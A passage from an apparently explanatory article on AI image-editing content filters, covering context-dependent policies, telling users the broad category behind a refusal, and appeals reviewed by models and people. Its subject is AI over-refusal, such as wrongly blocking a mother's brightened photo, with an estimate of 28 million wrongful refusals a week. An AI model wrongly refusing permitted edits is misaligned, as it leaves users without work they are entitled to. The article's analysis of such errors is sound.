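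Even a perfect filter of this kind would need someone to choose the right policy. In a general chat app, it's hard to tell whether a photo of a bare chest is for a doctor. Developers of a specialised medical app have better grounds to assume so, and could use a policy that allows such photos.

### Clear reasons and appeals

When PolicyShiftGuard blocks an image, it also outputs the category of rule the image broke, so a basic explanation need not slow a system down. Developers who use OpenAI's models could pass on the broad category they already receive for some refusals. A mother still wouldn't get her brightened photo, but she would know whether the system had blocked it for nudity or had failed. Giving only a broad category would also reveal much less to abusers trying to learn a filter's limits than giving very detailed reasons.

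She could also get the picture through an appeal. A slower, more accurate model could review the request first, as one already does for biology content at OpenAI. A person could review the remaining cases if the user agreed to let someone see the photo.

If users appealed 1 percent of the estimated 28 million wrongful refusals a week, and each appeal took a person one minute to review, the provider would need about 117 full-time reviewers, plus more to handle appeals against correct refusals. The reviewers' decisions would also help the provider estimate how often its filters wrongly refuse edits, if it accounted for the many users who never appeal.
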